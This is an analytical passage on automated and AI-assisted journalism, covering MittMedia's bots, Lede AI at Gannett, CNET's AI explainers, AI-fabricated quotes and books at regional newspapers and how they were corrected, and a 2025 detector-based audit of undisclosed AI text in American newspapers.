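The Swedish local publisher MittMedia used automation partly to sell subscriptions. It began in 2015 with weather forecasts and then added a sports robot called Rosalinda, which takes results from a database of 90,000 teams. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Rosalinda reports on every football, ice hockey and floorball match in the country.

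At the end of 2017 MittMedia launched a bot that writes a short text about every house sale in the local market. The bot looks for an angle, such as the highest price of the year, and gives each sale its own headline and a picture from Google Street View. It uses information that local papers had long printed as lists of buyers, sellers, addresses and prices.

Digiday's *Robot writers drove 1,000 paying subscribers for Swedish publisher MittMedia* reports that automated stories brought in those subscribers over one year, and that property stories were the most effective. MittMedia had nearly 80,000 digital subscribers at the time, so the gain was a little over 1 percent, and some of these people might have subscribed anyway. But each story cost almost nothing, so a thousand subscribers is still a good return.

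The figures for output and readership are less consistent. Press Gazette reports 61,800 property articles and 17.6 million page views in a year, or about 285 views per article. *What happens when bots become editors?* gives 64,000 stories and more than 3 million page views, or closer to 50 per story, though the two may cover different periods. Press Gazette also says that each site went from two property stories a month to 480 a week. Across 19 sites, that would be more than 470,000 a year, so 480 a week must be the total for the whole company, as Digiday reports, and is probably an early figure.

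United Robots, the company that sells both kinds of robot, also lets coaches add comments to match reports. Between 2018 and January 2020, 602 coaches supplied 6,272 comments to Swedish publishers. The comments add material that was not in the database, but nobody asks the coaches follow-up questions.

### Lede AI and the Gannett trial

Richland Source, a local news organisation in Mansfield, Ohio, has a newsroom of ten people and one full-time sports reporter. Its region has more than 20 high schools. Jay Allred, its chief executive, helped create Lede AI after the company started experimenting with automation in 2018. By 2023, Lede AI was producing reports on roughly 10,000 high school games a year across Ohio, and about half a dozen news organisations were using it, according to Poynter (2023).

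The scores come from ScoreStream, a service whose users, often fans at the game, enter results on their phones. Allred explained what happens next in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The software sorts each game into a scenario, such as a close game, a blowout, an overtime win or a late comeback. A game counts as a comeback if, for example, a team trails 20–14 after three quarters and wins 21–20. The software then takes a suitable template from its library, fills in the teams and scores, and publishes the story without anyone reading it first.

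Richland Source publishes these reports on its own site under the name Otto Newsdesk, with a feedback form and a note that an AI tool produced them. On a typical night, its reporters attend the three most important games and Lede AI covers three more. An editor can then phone the coaches and expand the automated reports.

Gannett began using Lede AI in mid-August 2023 in what Allred described as six or seven major markets. On 18 August the Columbus Dispatch published a report that called a football game a "close encounter of the athletic kind" and named no players. The first sentence of a soccer report the next day contained the template's variable names, WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT, instead of the teams' nicknames. The Washington Times (2023) found more odd phrases in other reports, including one that described a scoreboard as "in hibernation".

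Allred blamed the placeholders on bugs in code that his company had written for Gannett. The same code also produced stories with two opening paragraphs that gave the same facts in slightly different words. The odd phrases were written by a person and had been in the library for years. The programme's host, Micah Loewinger, found more than 140 articles from 2023 on Richland Source's own site that used "close encounters of the athletic kind" or a similar phrase. A cliché is harmless when a reporter uses it once, but a template repeats it whenever the same scenario comes up, and readers notice when several papers print it in the same week.

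Gannett paused the project before the end of the month, Axios reported in *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023). Its papers edited the stories and added a notice that this was "to correct errors in coding, programming or style". Bend Bulletin's *Gannett halts AI-written sports recaps after readers mocked the stories* described what had gone wrong, but readers could not tell from the notice whether a score had changed or only an awkward phrase.

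The Dispatch's ethics page required staff to verify AI-generated content before using it. Gannett did not answer when Axios asked whether anyone had reviewed the reports before publication. Probably no one read the soccer story. A simple automatic check would have stopped it by searching each finished text for variable names and holding back any story that contained one.

### What 99.9 percent accuracy means

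Two weeks before the Gannett launch, Allred told Poynter that Lede AI's stories were about 99.9 percent accurate, judging by reader complaints. Since some errors go unreported, he estimated the real figure at "probably more like 99.6%". At 10,000 games a year, the first rate would mean 10 wrong stories and the second 40.

Allred's two figures imply that readers report one wrong story in four, but he gave no evidence for that share, and the result depends heavily on it:

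| Share of wrong stories that readers report | Wrong stories per 1,000 | Wrong stories per 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 10 |
| 25 percent | 4 | 40 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 100 |
| 2 percent | 50 | 500 |

The last row could be realistic, since the newspapers in Scott Maier's research corrected an even smaller share of their faulty articles. Errors in high school sports reports may be corrected more often, because many readers were at the game or have a child on the team, and Richland Source puts a feedback form on every story. But Lede AI covers the whole state, and a report on a game 150 miles from Mansfield may have few readers who know the right score.

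Allred himself said that the stories are accurate "as long as the data is accurate". Comparing a random sample of reports with the schools' official results would test their accuracy. Even a sample of 500 could distinguish an error rate of 0.4 percent, which would produce about two wrong stories, from a rate of 5 percent, which would produce about 25.

A complaint rate is also a poor measure of whether the stories are any good. If the 2–1 score in the Dispatch's soccer report was right, the report might pass a strictly factual test despite its placeholders. So would the hibernating scoreboard and a report that leaves out who scored the winning goal. If no fan sends in a score, the game gets no report, and a missing report cannot count as an error.

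Lede AI may well have been 99.6 percent accurate on average at Richland Source, but that figure did not predict how new code would perform at Gannett. Axios put the number of Gannett's reports at dozens. Even if there were 100, an error rate of 0.4 percent would imply less than one faulty story, yet Allred acknowledged unfilled placeholders in a couple of them and repeated opening paragraphs in others.

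### What the systems added

RADAR and the Swedish property bot produced many stories that no reporter would have written. One journalist told Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling that the newsroom could not have covered some of RADAR's subjects on its own, because nobody had time to go through the data. Before the bot, house sales in Sweden had appeared mostly as lists.

The record in sport is more mixed. In Richland Source's region, the automated reports covered games that its three available reporters could not attend, and Allred said that the company had added staff since it began using AI. Across the rest of Ohio, some of the 10,000 games must have had a reporter from another paper. In Columbus, Gannett had recently closed ThisWeek Community News, a chain of suburban papers known for its local sports coverage, and the first football season without it began in August 2023. Some of the automated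 reports may therefore have covered the kind of games that reporters had covered a year earlier. United Robots says that at a small Swedish title using its software, reporters no longer write match reports and nobody works evenings. The editor considers this an improvement because young reporters used to write the reports late at night without supervision.

Lede AI now also offers stories about property transfers and restaurant inspections, according to LION Publishers' *AI adoption*. Both subjects come as structured data, as do official statistics on several of the critical information needs, especially health, education, transport and crime. Civic and political life is much harder to record as structured data. RADAR can list the most popular parliamentary petitions in each constituency, but no dataset records why a head teacher resigned or what a developer promised to get planning permission.

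Even where data exist, they usually come from the institution that a reporter would want to question. Police forces record the offences in the crime statistics, and hospitals report their own waiting times. A template can show that recorded crime fell by 6 percent in one town, but not whether officers had stopped recording some complaints. Official data are also slow and uneven. When the Barnet Post published its fostering story in December 2025, a household that left in April 2024 had been gone for 20 months. Ofsted's figures cover only England, and an editor in the British interviews said that RADAR had far more data for England than for the rest of the United Kingdom. A reporter in the same interviews estimated that more than 90 percent of the newsroom's work did not depend on a data service.

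## How newsrooms corrected AI errors: CNET and two regional newspapers

Unlike a template's mistakes, a language model's rarely share a single cause, so editors who find one mistake have to reread everything else the model helped write. CNET, an American technology news site, reread its AI-drafted stories in January 2023 and corrected more than half of them. In 2025 two regional newspapers, the Wisconsin State Journal and the Chicago Sun-Times, had to withdraw invented material that individual writers had obtained from AI tools.

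### CNET's finance explainers

In November 2022 CNET's personal finance team began testing what the company called an "internally designed AI engine". Editors outlined each story, the software drafted the text, and the editors expanded and revised it. By January the team had published 77 short explainers, with headlines such as "How to Close a Bank Account". They made up about 1 percent of everything CNET published in that time, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* counted 78 stories, as many as 12 of them in a single day. It also noted that plain questions make good headlines for attracting Google searches, and that CNET earns advertising money from the clicks.

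The byline on these stories was "CNET Money Staff". PBS later reported that readers had to click on it to learn that software had been involved. Futurism, another technology site, revealed the practice in January 2023. A week later, Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) described mistakes in an explainer called "What Is Compound Interest?". CNET corrected that story only after Futurism contacted it about some of the errors.

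The explainer used the example of a savings account with $10,000 in it, earning 3 percent interest compounded once a year. It gave the saver's earnings after one year as $10,300. The correct calculation is:

Interest earned: $10,000 × 0.03 = $300

Balance after one year: $10,000 + $300 = $10,300

The draft had presented the whole $10,300 balance as one year's interest on $10,000, about 34 times the correct figure of $300. In the second year the bank would pay 3 percent on $10,300, or $309. The additional $9 is the effect of compounding, which the article was supposed to explain. A second example built on the first and repeated the mistake.

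An editor could easily have missed this error because $10,300 is the correct account balance, and multiplying $10,000 by 1.03 would have confirmed it. The sentence was false only because it used "earn" for the whole balance, which includes the original $10,000.

CNET's correction covered three more errors. The explainer wrongly described one-year certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term savings account, as compounding only once a year. It gave the wrong cost for a five-year car loan at 4 percent. It confused the annual percentage rate, which leaves out compounding, with the annual percentage yield, which includes it. At 3 percent compounded monthly, for example, the yield is 3.04 percent.

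CNET had promised that its staff reviewed and fact-checked each of these articles. Gizmodo argued that checking an AI draft is a different task from editing a colleague's work. An editor can normally assume that the writer of a basic explainer has tried to get the facts right, and concentrate on the doubtful passages. With an AI draft, the editor has to give every phrase the same attention, which is hard to sustain over a dozen stories a day.

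### Why 41 of 77 is not an error rate

CNET then audited all the AI-drafted stories. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, announced on 25 January that a "small number" had needed substantial correction and several others had minor problems, but she did not give a total. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reported corrections on 41 of the 77 stories, or 53 percent.

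Some of those corrections had little to do with facts. CNET filled in incomplete company names, rewrote passages its senior editors considered vague, and replaced phrases that closely resembled other publishers' work. CNET said that either its plagiarism checker had missed those phrases or the editor had not used it properly. A story corrected for one vague sentence therefore counts the same as the compound interest explainer, which had five errors.

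The 53 percent figure also comes from stories that people had already edited. The raw drafts were probably worse, although editors may have introduced a few mistakes of their own. The result depended heavily on how thoroughly CNET checked. In mid-January, only the compound interest explainer, 1.3 percent of the 77 stories, had well-documented errors. Eight days later, the share was 53 percent of the same stories.

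The share of claims that were wrong would be much lower than the share of stories corrected. If each explainer made 20 factual claims, each with the same independent chance of being wrong, and every correction concerned a false claim, then about 3.7 percent of claims were wrong. At that rate, about 53 percent of explainers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.963²⁰ ≈ 0.53).

CNET's statement mentioned no similar audit of explainers written by people, so there is no human correction rate to compare with the 53 percent for its AI stories. CNET's rate is high partly because it checked, and newspapers that correct few stories, like those in Scott Maier's research, are not necessarily more accurate. The audit also covered only one program from late 2022 and one type of story, so it is a poor guide to the models newsrooms use now.

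The audit showed that CNET's original editing had been inadequate. CNET paused the tool, changed the byline to "CNET Money" and moved the AI disclosure so readers could see it without clicking. In June 2023 it adopted a policy that no story would be produced entirely by an AI tool, The Decoder reported. That policy would have allowed the 77 explainers, because editors had worked on all of them.

### The Wisconsin State Journal and the Brayton Lot

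The Wisconsin State Journal is a daily newspaper in Madison, owned by the chain Lee Enterprises. One Sunday in July 2025, it published a front-page story about plans to redevelop the Brayton Lot, a site near the city centre. The story contained AI-generated quotes and false details of the plans, according to City Cast Madison's *The Inside Story on the State Journal’s AI Scandal* (2025).

The newspaper took the story off its website later the same day. Shreiner writes in *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* that it replaced the story with a newly reported article and a note. In the note, the newspaper explained that the original had included information and quotes from a fabricated source, and attributed them to unauthorised use of AI. The newspaper then fired the reporter, Audrey Korte.

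Korte had used Microsoft's Copilot, which Lee had installed on her work computer. She later told Isthmus, the Madison publication that broke the story, that the State Journal had given her no training in using it and no written AI policy. Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, acknowledged that journalists should know some basics even without such guidance. But in an interview for The Daily Cardinal's *Madison media organizations weigh ethical AI usage in journalism* (2025), he called the case "an organizational failure" because the company had not discussed with its staff how they would use AI.

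Both criticisms seem fair. Reporters do not need an AI policy to know that a quotation must come from a real person. But if Korte's account is right, Lee gave its staff a program that can invent quotations but no written rules for using it, so it is hard to say which uses were unauthorised. Whoever edited the front page also missed that one of the sources did not exist. Judith Davidoff, the editor of Isthmus, told The Daily Cardinal that newsrooms everywhere are short-staffed, which makes misuse of AI harder to catch.

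Two other Madison newsrooms were not much better prepared, and firing one reporter would not have protected either of them from the same mistake. Isthmus had no AI policy until the incident prompted it to ask Dodds for help, and The Capital Times was still studying other organisations' policies when Shreiner was writing.

### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a 64-page supplement called "Heat Index", which included a summer reading list. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the books on the list were invented. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* gave two examples of invented books credited to real authors: *Tidewater*, a climate novel by Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller by Andy Weir.

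Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who wrote most of the supplement, told 404 Media that he sometimes used AI for background and had not checked the results this time. The problems may have gone beyond the books. An article on hammocks quoted a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado and cited a paper of hers in an academic journal. 404 Media found no trace of the paper in the journal or of such a professor on the university's website, according to extracts reproduced in *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* (Miller, 2025).

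The supplement came from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst. King Features had a rule against creating content with AI, but Buscaglia had not told the company that he was using it. *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (Willison, 2025) quotes a vice president of Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the Sun-Times, who said that nobody there had reviewed the section. She or he said the company did not usually review inserts from King Features, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher. Looking up the titles in a library catalogue would have taken a few minutes, but the newspaper thought King Features had checked the section, and King Features relied on Buscaglia.

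Two months earlier, a fifth of the Sun-Times's staff had accepted buyouts, as WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* notes. The buyouts probably did not cause this error, because the paper had not reviewed such inserts before then either. The journalists' union said its members had not known about the supplement.

The Philadelphia Inquirer had distributed the same supplement, dated 15 May, so the list had been in print for several days before a book podcaster noticed the false titles and posted about them. Fortune reported that both papers removed the supplement from their digital editions. The Sun-Times replaced it with a note, did not charge subscribers for the edition, and promised to label material bought from outside and hold it to the paper's own editorial standards. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia.

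### What readers learn from a correction

Newsrooms that find an AI error after publication can correct the story in place, replace it with a note or delete the faulty text without comment. Some also pause the system that produced the error. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mistakes kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette, includes several more recent examples. The table compares six responses.

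| Outlet | Response | Did readers learn what was wrong? | Did they learn that AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, 2023 | Corrected stories in place | Yes, from editors' notes | Yes, from the new disclosure |
| New York Times, 2026 | Corrected the story in place | Yes | Yes |
| Wisconsin State Journal, 2025 | Published a new version with a note | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Chicago Sun-Times, 2025 | Replaced the section with a note | Only that it was inaccurate | Yes |
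| Mississippi Free Press, 2026 | Replaced the text with a note | Not from the note | Only from a separate explanation |
| Telegraph, 2026 | Deleted a paragraph | No | No |

Correcting a story in place gives readers the most information when the rest of it is sound. The New York Times quoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre as calling members of parliament who switch parties "turncoats", but an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The paper replaced it with something he had said. In an added note, the paper explained what had happened and said the reporter should have checked the tool's output. By then, the false quotation had been online for more than two weeks.

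When most of a story is unreliable, there may be little left to correct. The State Journal handled this well by reporting the story again, giving Madison residents accurate information about the Brayton Lot as well as an apology for the false version. The Sun-Times explained in its note that a freelancer had used AI, but did not list the invented books or say which other articles in the 64 pages were unreliable. The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, said in its note only that an opinion column "did not meet MFP's standards". Readers had to find a separate message from the section's editor, Kevin Edwards, to learn that AI had written the column and its author was fictitious.

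Removing a whole article also makes it harder to see what was wrong with it. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew a story in which a reporter had attributed invented quotations to a software engineer. The site acknowledged in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had produced them. But Aftermath objected that newsrooms normally edit and update a faulty story instead of removing it. For readers, the best solution would probably be to keep the story online with the false quotations clearly marked, although they would then stay in circulation.

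In May 2026 a Telegraph article on Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping included a paragraph offering "two additional subheads", apparently a chatbot's reply to an editing request. The paper removed the paragraph soon after publication without a correction and declined to comment. The missing correction did little harm in itself, because the paragraph did not misinform anyone about Trump or Xi. But the paragraph was the only sign readers had that someone had used AI on the article, and the Telegraph never explained how it was used.

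Pausing a system, as CNET and Gannett did, the latter with its automated sports reports, prevents new errors but doesn't correct stories already online. CNET's pause was useful because CNET also audited stories it had already published.

None of these methods reliably corrects copies on other sites or in print. The State Journal could replace its story online within hours, but not in the Sunday papers it had already delivered. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT accounts originating in Iran had helped to place almost 100 articles under false bylines in about a dozen outlets. One of these outlets, the Florida weekly *Port St Joe Star*, took its column down. An apparently identical column in another Florida paper, the *Apalachicola Times*, was still online when Tobitt updated the list in mid-October. The *Star*'s publisher had not verified the author because the column came from a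 think tank that regularly sent him material. The Sun-Times had trusted King Features in much the same way.

Nobody seems to have repeated Maier's corrections research with AI-written stories, so the evidence on how newsrooms correct them comes mostly from individual cases. The rules newsrooms adopted afterwards are mainly about prevention. Ars Technica now forbids staff to use AI to extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source. The *Ottawa Citizen*, which had published three opinion pieces by a writer who apparently did not exist, requires new opinion writers to meet one of its journalists in person. These rules should prevent some errors, but they do not cover how to word a correction or who should tell other publishers that carried the story.

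### What the Press Gazette tracker can show

The tracker, as updated on 13 October 2026, has 21 entries for 2026, 10 for 2025 and none for 2024. More newsrooms were using AI by 2026, and more people were looking for mistakes, so these counts do not show that AI errors doubled in a year or that there were none in 2024. The tracker also omits the Wisconsin State Journal and Gannett's sports reports, so it is incomplete even for well-publicised American cases.

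A list of known failures cannot give an error rate, because it leaves out the errors nobody noticed and the AI-assisted stories published without a problem. Thirty bad stories could be a high or a low rate, depending on how many were published in total.

The entries also range from false facts to fake authors and writers who broke a publisher's rules. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a disclaimer to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to shorten his draft, which the paper's code prohibits. Less than two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying it expressed his genuine opinion. Both columns appear in the tracker, although the complaints were about how they were written rather than their accuracy.

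Details in the list also need checking. According to its heading for CNET, the site removed its AI-generated articles, but CNET said in a statement that it had corrected them.

The tracker is more useful for showing how errors come to light, often because someone outside the newsroom finds them. A reader told the New York Times that one of its book reviews resembled an earlier review in the Guardian, and a freelancer who had used AI then admitted that the tool had copied from the Guardian's review. The magazine *Science* published an article by an impostor using a real journalist's name, and learned of it three months later when it saw the journalist's warnings online.

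Local papers have fewer readers to catch errors. In 2024, a reporter at the *Cody Enterprise* in Wyoming published AI-generated quotations, including a made-up one attributed to the state's governor. According to Fortune (2024), the governor's staff learned about the quotation only when CJ Baker, a reporter at the nearby *Powell Tribune*, called to ask about it. Cody and Powell still had two newspapers between them, but many American counties no longer have two.

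## The 2025 audit of AI text in American newspapers

Known errors cannot show how much AI text newspapers publish without anyone noticing. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), computer scientists at the University of Maryland, tried to measure this with an AI detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. They ran it on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers and found AI text in about 9 percent of them. They published the paper, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). False alarms could account for only a small part of the 9 percent, but the figure includes AI text that the newspapers' own staff did not produce.

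### How the researchers chose the articles

The researchers started from an online directory of 6,175 newspaper websites. They dropped sites that did not load or had no working RSS feed (a machine-readable list of a site's newest articles), which left 1,528. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each feed. For the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and some other newspapers, they took articles from a commercial archive instead.

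The sample was large but not random. It leaves out three-quarters of the sites in the directory and every paper that appears only in print. A weekly with a neglected website is less likely to have a working feed, and it could use more or less AI than average. The 9 percent is also a share of articles, so an unread weather alert counts as much as a front-page investigation. Some stories count several times, since 16,580 articles were identical or very similar to another in the sample. Most often, this happened when several papers carried the same Associated Press story.

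### How the detector labels an article

The detector, Pangram, is a neural network trained on human writing and on AI imitations of it. Pangram co-founder Bradley Emi describes the method in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025). After a first round of training, the company searches large collections of text for human writing that is hard for the network to classify, generates similar AI texts, and retrains the network on both. The research group Epoch AI notes that GPTZero, a rival product, instead relies on how predictable the words are, since language models tend to choose likely ones.

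Pangram splits an article into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores into a verdict on the whole, as AI News Audit's *AI Detection Metrics Explained* sets out on the study's website. A detector of this kind needs a threshold, τ, above which a score, s, counts as AI. It can then make two kinds of error:

False positive rate = P(s ≥ τ | a person wrote the text)

False negative rate = P(s < τ | a language model wrote the text)

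Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Pangram's makers set it to avoid false positives because they consider a false accusation worse than a miss.

The researchers used Pangram's verdicts to label each article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. In a mixed article, some segments look human-written and others look AI-generated. The researchers also counted articles as mixed if Pangram had marked them only "possibly AI" or "likely AI", so the group includes some articles for which the software's result was uncertain. The label also does not show what the AI tool did. An article could be labeled mixed whether the reporter had a chatbot polish two paragraphs or wrote two paragraphs and generated the rest.

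### Where the AI text appeared

Pangram labelled 5.24 percent of the articles AI-generated and 3.98 percent mixed. Together these make 9.22 percent, slightly more than the 17,059 flagged articles imply (9.15 percent), so one of the published shares is probably off by a few hundredths of a point. The rate varied widely between groups:

| Group of articles | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
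|---|---|
| Papers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Boone Newsmedia papers | 18.3% |
| Advance Publications papers | 13.4% |
| Lee Enterprises papers | Under 2% |

The gap between small and large papers is uncertain. The researchers had circulation figures for only about half of the newspapers, mostly from around 2019. The gap also narrowed when they gave each newspaper equal weight. On average, Pangram flagged 8.5 percent of the articles at 750 smaller papers and 5.0 percent at the 24 largest. Most of the smaller papers had few flagged articles, with a median of 2.9 percent, but a few published little else, including the Argonaut, whose reporters were AI personas. The difference in averages was statistically significant, but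 a rank-based test, which a few extreme papers cannot dominate, found no significant difference.

Ownership probably explains part of this pattern. Boone's papers had AI text in many subjects, including two-thirds of their science and technology articles. At Advance it was concentrated in weather, where Pangram flagged 74.4 percent of the articles. Advance owns the Alabama site al.com, which may partly explain why Alabama had one of the highest rates of any state, at 13.9 percent. Lee had a low rate, but its Wisconsin State Journal printed invented quotations on the front page that same summer.

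Weather articles were flagged at the highest rate of any subject but made up few of the flagged articles. Weather accounted for only 0.76 percent of the sample, or about 1,400 articles, of which roughly 390 were flagged. Crime, law and justice had a much lower rate but accounted for 10.9 percent of the sample, so it had more than 1,000 flagged articles. These counts are approximate because a language model assigned the subjects and agreed with human checkers only 77 percent of the time.

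### Opinion pages and ten reporters

The researchers also examined 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The flagged share rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. In summer 2025 it was 4.56 percent, against 0.71 percent for news articles in the same three papers. Most of the flagged pieces were mixed, and guest contributors wrote more of them than staff columnists did.

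After the 2026 dispute over Stanley Druckenmiller's column, Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reported a similar check of one month of guest pieces in the same papers. Pangram labelled 10 of the 310 pieces as AI and another 40 as partly AI, 16 percent in total. That is more than three times the rate found a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Semafor left out staff columnists and probably used a newer version of the detector.

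Russell and colleagues also collected about 20,000 articles by ten reporters who had worked both before and after ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles from before the release, then 15.7 percent of those from 2023 and 40.4 percent of those from 2025. None of the ten reporters disclosed using AI. The researchers chose them because several of their recent articles had already been flagged, so the increase can't be generalized to other reporters. But the low rate for their earlier articles shows that Pangram did not simply mistake their usual style for AI.

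### How many of the flags could be false

Pangram puts its false positive rate for news at 0.001 percent, or one article in 100,000. If people had written all 186,507 articles in the sample, at that rate Pangram would wrongly flag about two as AI-written. The table compares this with three higher rates.

| Assumed false positive rate | Expected false flags | Share of the 17,059 flagged articles |
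|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Pangram's figure for news) | 2 | 0.01% |
| 0.08% (an independent test on news) | 149 | 0.9% |
| 0.115% (opinion pieces from 2022) | 215 | 1.3% |
| 1% (a deliberately pessimistic assumption) | 1,865 | 10.9% |

Even if Pangram's false positive rate were 1 percent, a thousand times what the company reports, about 15,200 flagged articles would remain, or 8 percent of the sample, so the overall result does not depend on the company's figure being accurate.

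A false positive rate of 0.001 percent looks too low, at least for opinion writing. In the study's own data, shown in the third row, Pangram flagged 5 of 4,344 opinion pieces from 2022, most of which appeared before ChatGPT's release that November. A rate of 0.001 percent would produce about 0.04 false flags. One or two contributors may have had early access to a language model, but a true rate nearer 0.1 percent is a simpler explanation.

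The independent test is too small to confirm a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, which would take some 300,000 articles. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors and found Pangram the most accurate, but they used only 300 human-written news articles. Their false-positive rate for Pangram, 0.08 percent, is a quarter of the 0.33 percent that one false flag among 300 would produce, which suggests that Pangram wrongly flagged one article in one of four comparisons. Even finding no false flags in 300 articles would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent.

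The national papers provide a better upper limit on the false positive rate. Pangram flagged 0.71 percent of their 10,129 news articles, and that figure includes any false positives, so the rate for this kind of writing is unlikely to be as high as 1 percent. Even a small false positive rate matters, however, where few articles are flagged. At 1 percent, more than half of the flags at papers with circulation above 100,000 would be false. The corrected rates would then be about 0.7 percent at those papers and 8.3 percent at smaller ones, which would make the contrast sharper.

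A check with a second detector raised more doubt about Pangram's labels than about the total. The researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 500 labelled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the first group but only 392 of the second. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to how the two products treat partly AI text. But they counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI, so GPTZero must have labelled the other 108 articles in the second group entirely human. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero missed fewer than 2 percent of news articles written entirely by a model. Many of the 108 are therefore probably a mix of human and AI writing, such as AI drafts that an editor reworked.

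Pangram also misses some AI text. In June 2026 Epoch AI gave three language models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 30 of the 297 imitations, although it caught all 297 passages written from a basic prompt. None of these texts was news, but a reporter could easily give a model a few old stories and ask for another in the same style.

### Edited, translated and borrowed text

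Labels for individual articles are less dependable than the total. James Taranto, a Wall Street Journal columnist, ran three of the Journal's flagged op-eds through Pangram's website and got different results from the study's. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) reports that one came out as entirely human and another as mixed. The writer of the mixed one said he had used no AI, while the writer of the third said she had sometimes pasted in AI-edited text. The study used version 2 of the detector, and the website may have run a newer one. That would explain the changes, but readers still wouldn't know which label to believe.

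Pangram flagged 31 percent of the articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, against 8 percent of those in English. To test whether machine translation was causing false flags, the researchers translated 300 English articles with a language model. Only 4 of the 100 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written were flagged in Spanish, while 32 of the 200 it had flagged in English no longer were. Translation into Spanish therefore hides AI text more often than it causes false flags. This doesn't hold for every language, since 28 human-written articles were flagged after translation into Japanese. The researchers also tested only one translation model.

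Newspapers also print text that other people send them. The Calexico Chronicle published a human-written article about a school grant containing a quotation that Pangram identified as AI text. The quotation was probably already AI-written when the reporter received it. At Adams Publishing Group, Pangram flagged less than 2 percent of all articles but 27.4 percent of obituaries, perhaps because families had drafted them with a chatbot. A paper that reprints an AI-written press release gets flagged even if nobody in its newsroom has used AI. Small papers are the most affected because they have few staff to rewrite what they receive.

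Template stories cause the opposite problem. People wrote the sentences in the AP's earnings reports and RADAR's local statistics stories, so "human-written" is the right label even though software assembled the articles. The 9 percent figure therefore leaves out much of the automated journalism that newspapers have published since 2014. Emi advises against using Pangram on template-based writing, so its labels for these stories may also be unreliable. Formulaic text is difficult to classify, and he reports a false positive rate of 0.23 percent for recipes, 230 times the rate for news. Some weather reports are similarly formulaic, but many of Advance's flags are probably correct, because its sites say that generative AI drafted the stories.

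### Five disclosures in 100 articles

To find out whether readers were told, the researchers read 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, each from a different newspaper. Only five disclosed AI use, according to the 2026 conference version of Russell and colleagues' paper. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be from 2 to 11 percent. All five were weather forecasts, air quality alerts or similar reports. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, quotes a disclosure from Advance's PennLive, which says that staff reviewed and edited an AI draft.

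The preprint says that 91 percent of publishers did not disclose AI use, while Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* gives 97 percent. Both figures seem to count newspapers without a public AI policy rather than articles without a notice, so neither should replace the count of five articles in 100. In the preprint, 91 of the 100 newspapers had no such policy, seven allowed AI under certain conditions and two prohibited it. Pangram's page mentions only three papers with disclosure policies, which would leave 97.

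The researchers took one article from each newspaper, so a chain that labels hundreds of weather stories carries little weight in the sample. The share of all flagged articles with a notice could therefore be higher than 5 percent, but probably not by much, because flagged weather stories make up only about 2 percent of the total. The check also left out mixed articles, where many editors might see no need for a notice if a chatbot had only tidied the grammar.

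Two of the seven newspapers whose written policies allowed AI had each published a flagged article without the disclosure their own rules required. Pangram also flagged one article each from the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, the two newspapers that prohibited AI-written stories, but a single flag cannot prove that either broke its rule.

### Were the flagged articles less accurate?

The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found inaccuracies in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. One AI-labelled article in the Suncoast News covered a meeting of a local board of commissioners, but most of its quotations did not match the transcript. Another, in the Advocate-Messenger, praised the paper for printing five days a week, though it prints only twice a week.

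A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, but AI may not be the only cause. The flagged articles came disproportionately from certain owners and small papers, which may also have fewer editors. If the reviewers knew which articles Pangram had flagged, they may have checked those more thoroughly. The researchers call all of these errors hallucinations, but some may have come from a source. For example, an LA Sentinel article said that 52 percent of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the correct figure was 19 percent. The sentence begins "We know" and reads like a quotation.

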